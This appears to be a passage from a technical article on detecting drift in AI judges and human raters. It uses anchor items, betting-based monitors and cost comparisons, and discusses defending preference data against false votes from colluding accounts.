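In a harder test, Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five qualities in HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the main monitor. On each dataset, only the judge changed in 60 runs, and the product also became worse in another 60. The table shows how many of these 120 runs ended with the verdict "system".

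| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

With a window of 300, the rule therefore correctly identified the judge as changed in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. In seven of the ten errors, the product had also become worse, so the verdict was half right. The rule did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, so the anchor alarm came after a median of 205 items, compared with 370 on HelpSteer2.

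When only the product became worse, the rule correctly identified the product as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It attributed the change to the judge in two runs on each dataset and missed the rest. A wider window didn't change these counts, but it delays the attribution. On HelpSteer2, the main alarm came a median of about 585 items after the product became worse, and the team would then have to wait up to 300 more items before attributing the change to the product.

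Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test compares a recent window of scores with the baseline each time a new score arrives. Page–Hinkley adds up deviations from the average and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, which Li set using 60 streams without a change. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first and the TL;DR result second.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected new version | Detected stricter prompt |
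|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The rolling z-test was fast but nearly useless, since most of its alarms would have occurred even without a change of judge. All 60 runs in a setting use the same items and the same change of judge. The runs give a good estimate of how often the method catches these two changes, but they don't show how it would handle others.

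### Changes that an average can hide

Li's anchors reveal a change in the judge's average gap from human labels. That gap would stay the same if the judge began giving every item its old average score, even though those scores would be useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar real case. Mistral Small 3.2, an update to an open model, gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Its average score had also moved, but correcting the average wouldn't have restored the lost differences between proposals.

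Zhang and Yang recommend collecting about 200 anchor scores before switching to a new judge. The team first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, and if so, it should reject the judge. It then checks whether the order of the items has changed, in which case it should rescore the old items. Finally, it checks whether the average has moved, in which case it should adjust the scale. The choice of anchors also affects the measured shift. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader pool, a difference that could be chance.

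### Giving the anchors enough of the budget

If the anchors are too slow to reveal a change in the judge, the main monitor wrongly attributes that change to the product. Li showed this by lowering the judge's scores by 0.25 on average and using a window of 50 items. With 200 anchors and one rescored every five items, the rule never attributed a change in the judge alone to the product on HelpSteer2. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, it did so in 48 of 60 runs, and in 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

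On HelpSteer2, the median anchor alarm came after 120 items at the faster rate and 420 at the slower one. By then the judge had rescored 24 and 21 anchors, respectively, so the delay seems to depend on how often the judge scores an anchor rather than on how many anchors the set contains.

With a better main monitor, more judge changes are mistaken for product changes unless the anchors improve too. With the stricter prompt and one anchor every five items, the share of judge changes mistaken for product changes rose from 7% to 33% as the strong judge's share of HelpSteer2 items rose from 10% to 30%. A team should therefore choose its main monitor first, then add enough anchors to raise the alarm sooner, and then widen the window to catch the remaining cases.

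### Costs and evidence-triggered escalation

Li estimates that a call to the strong judge costs $0.00156, so scoring 1,000 items with it costs $1.56. A call to the cheap judge costs an eighth as much. The main set-up costs about 64% of what it costs to score every item with the strong judge: 12.5% for the cheap judge, 30% for the strong judge's sample, 20% for the anchors, and a little for variation in sampling. A minimal set-up costs 21% but misses most faults in the product.

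The strong judge's sample doesn't have to stay at a fixed rate. Under evidence-triggered escalation, the probability of using the strong judge on an item is

π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (wealth / limit),

where π₀ is the minimum rate and the wealth comes from earlier items on the same topic. With π₀ at 10% and a limit of 300, the probability is 19% at a wealth of 30 and 55% at 150. The false alarm guarantee still holds because the rule uses only past results. The table shows how often each approach missed a fall in quality on one topic, without the cost of anchors.

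| Use of the strong judge | Cost compared with scoring everything | Missed severe falls | Missed mild falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% | 33% | 12% | 50% |
| Fixed 30% | 43% | 5% | 27% |
| Escalation from 10% | 28% | 22% | 53% |

Escalation saves some money but misses slightly more falls. Li considers this consistent with Sfyraki and Wang's theorem on adaptive sampling. A rule that called the strong judge whenever the cheap judge's score was near the normal level missed no mild falls, but it cost about 88% as much as scoring everything. Another published rule never increased its sampling because the cheap judge scored the answers too high.

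### From AI judges to human raters

Testing organisations already use old answers to monitor human judges. NAEP, the US national assessment of school students, has current scorers mark a pool of responses from an earlier assessment and compares their marks with the original ones. Specialists call this trend scoring.

The way an organisation selects old responses for rescoring can make scorers seem to change when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, illustrate this with responses first scored 1 or 2 that are equally likely to get either score when rescored. If 90 of 100 selected responses first scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the scorers look stricter. If 80 of them first scored 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the scorers look more lenient. Their solution is to compare the rescoring with a second set of scores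 from the original occasion, separately for each first score. A developer who picked only comparisons in which the longer answer had won would likewise see a false shift towards short answers.

Li tested only AI judges, so the following design for preference votes is an inference from that work and from trend scoring. While the stream is still normal, the developer stores a random set of comparisons as anchors, along with judgements of them from ordinary accounts and trusted reviewers. Accounts then judge some of the anchors again each week. If their choices shift, the raters have changed, because the questions and answers are the same, but this doesn't show why.

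Fresh judgements from trusted reviewers on the same anchors provide the missing comparison. If their choices have moved as well, the change is drift; otherwise, either the votes are false or the reviewers don't represent the users. The table shows the expected share of shorter code answers under each explanation when the share in ordinary votes has risen from 50% to 95%.

| Explanation | Accounts on anchors | Reviewers on anchors | Reviewers on current comparisons |
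|---|---|---|---|
| Honest taste has changed | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Votes are false | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewers don't share users' new taste | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| The chatbot's answers have changed | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Votes are false and the attacker recognises anchors | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a new version of the chatbot fills its longer code answers with repetition. Honest people and the reviewers then choose the shorter answer much more often, though their tastes haven't changed. Without anchors, the developer would mistake this for drift and might teach the chatbot to leave out explanations that people still want.

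About ten reviewer checks on the code anchors and ten on current code comparisons, together a tenth of the weekly budget, are usually enough to tell 95% from 50%. These checks can't distinguish false votes from unrepresentative reviewers. To do that, the developer can look at how accounts that have passed an identity check judge the anchors. If these accounts have also moved to 95%, the reviewers don't represent the users. If the reviewers have moved only part of the way, to 80% for example, drift and corruption may both be present.

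Li's anchor monitor pools all subjects because a new AI judge probably changes the judgments on all of them, but human taste can change on just one, such as code. Suppose 2% of the comparisons that accounts see are anchors, or 200 a week, and 60 of those are about code. With a 5% false alarm rate and the best stakes, a pooled monitor would need about 100 anchors to detect a change on code alone. Monitoring ten subjects separately raises each limit from 40 to 400, but 12 code anchors are then enough, and they arrive among the first 40 or so anchors of all subjects.

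Collecting forty anchors takes about a day and a half, whereas 12 ordinary code votes arrive in about 40 minutes. As in Li's under-provisioned set-up, the main alarm comes long before the anchors can reveal a change in the raters. The developer should therefore wait several days before concluding that the answers have changed and the raters have not.

Human anchors also need a margin for error. If the old baseline of 50% comes from 200 judgements on code, the true share could easily be 53.5%. A gambler betting against exactly 50% would then raise a false alarm after about 2,400 code anchors, or 40 weeks. Betting against "at most 60%" prevents this and raises the number of anchors needed to detect a rise to 95% only from 12 to 18.

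Timing can affect the judgements too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found 18 people whose accuracy in labelling the CIFAR-10H photos fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement was 0.98 (1 is perfect) when they labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. This is only a correlation, but accounts and reviewers should still judge the anchors in the same week, at varied points in their sessions.

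### Stale anchors and recognisable anchors

Stored labels can become outdated. Li notes that if the standard itself changes, the anchors still correctly show that the judge disagrees with the labels, but the judge may not be at fault. Confirmed preference drift is one such change. Once the reviewers have moved to 95% on code, the developer should replace the old baseline of 50%. Otherwise, the monitor will keep raising alarms about a known change, and those alarms may hide the next change.

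The new baseline should come from reviewers or confirmed accounts. If it came from all accounts, an attacker could shift the votes slightly before each update and never move far enough from the latest baseline to raise an alarm. The developer can guard against this by keeping the original labels on some anchors, so that the small shifts add up when votes are compared with those labels.

Anchors also go out of date, for example when programmers stop using the software in the questions. Anchors that no longer resemble the stream can exaggerate a change, as the constructed set did for Gemma, or miss one. The developer can replace a few at a time and run the old and new sets together for some weeks, to avoid mistaking a jump caused by the replacement for a change in the raters.

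Attackers may be able to recognise the anchors. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that colluding workers can exploit the limited size of a set of gold questions, and according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers flag questions that come up repeatedly. An attacker who recognised the anchors could answer them as honest raters used to, making it look as if the chatbot's answers had changed. The reviewers' checks on current comparisons expose this, because reviewers favour the shorter answer 95% of the time if the answers really have changed and 50% of the time if the votes are false.

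A larger set makes repeats rarer. If 180 false accounts each see one random anchor a week from a set of 200, about 45 anchors come up at least twice in the first week. With 2,000 anchors, the number falls to about eight. Reviewers need to label only a random sample of the 2,000, because the design compares averages.

Ordinary users normally vote on answers to their own questions, so they can easily spot an anchor as a question they didn't ask. The design therefore suits paid annotators better. For ordinary users, the developer can ask confirmed volunteers to judge the anchors openly and check everyone else's votes against reviewers' judgements of current comparisons.
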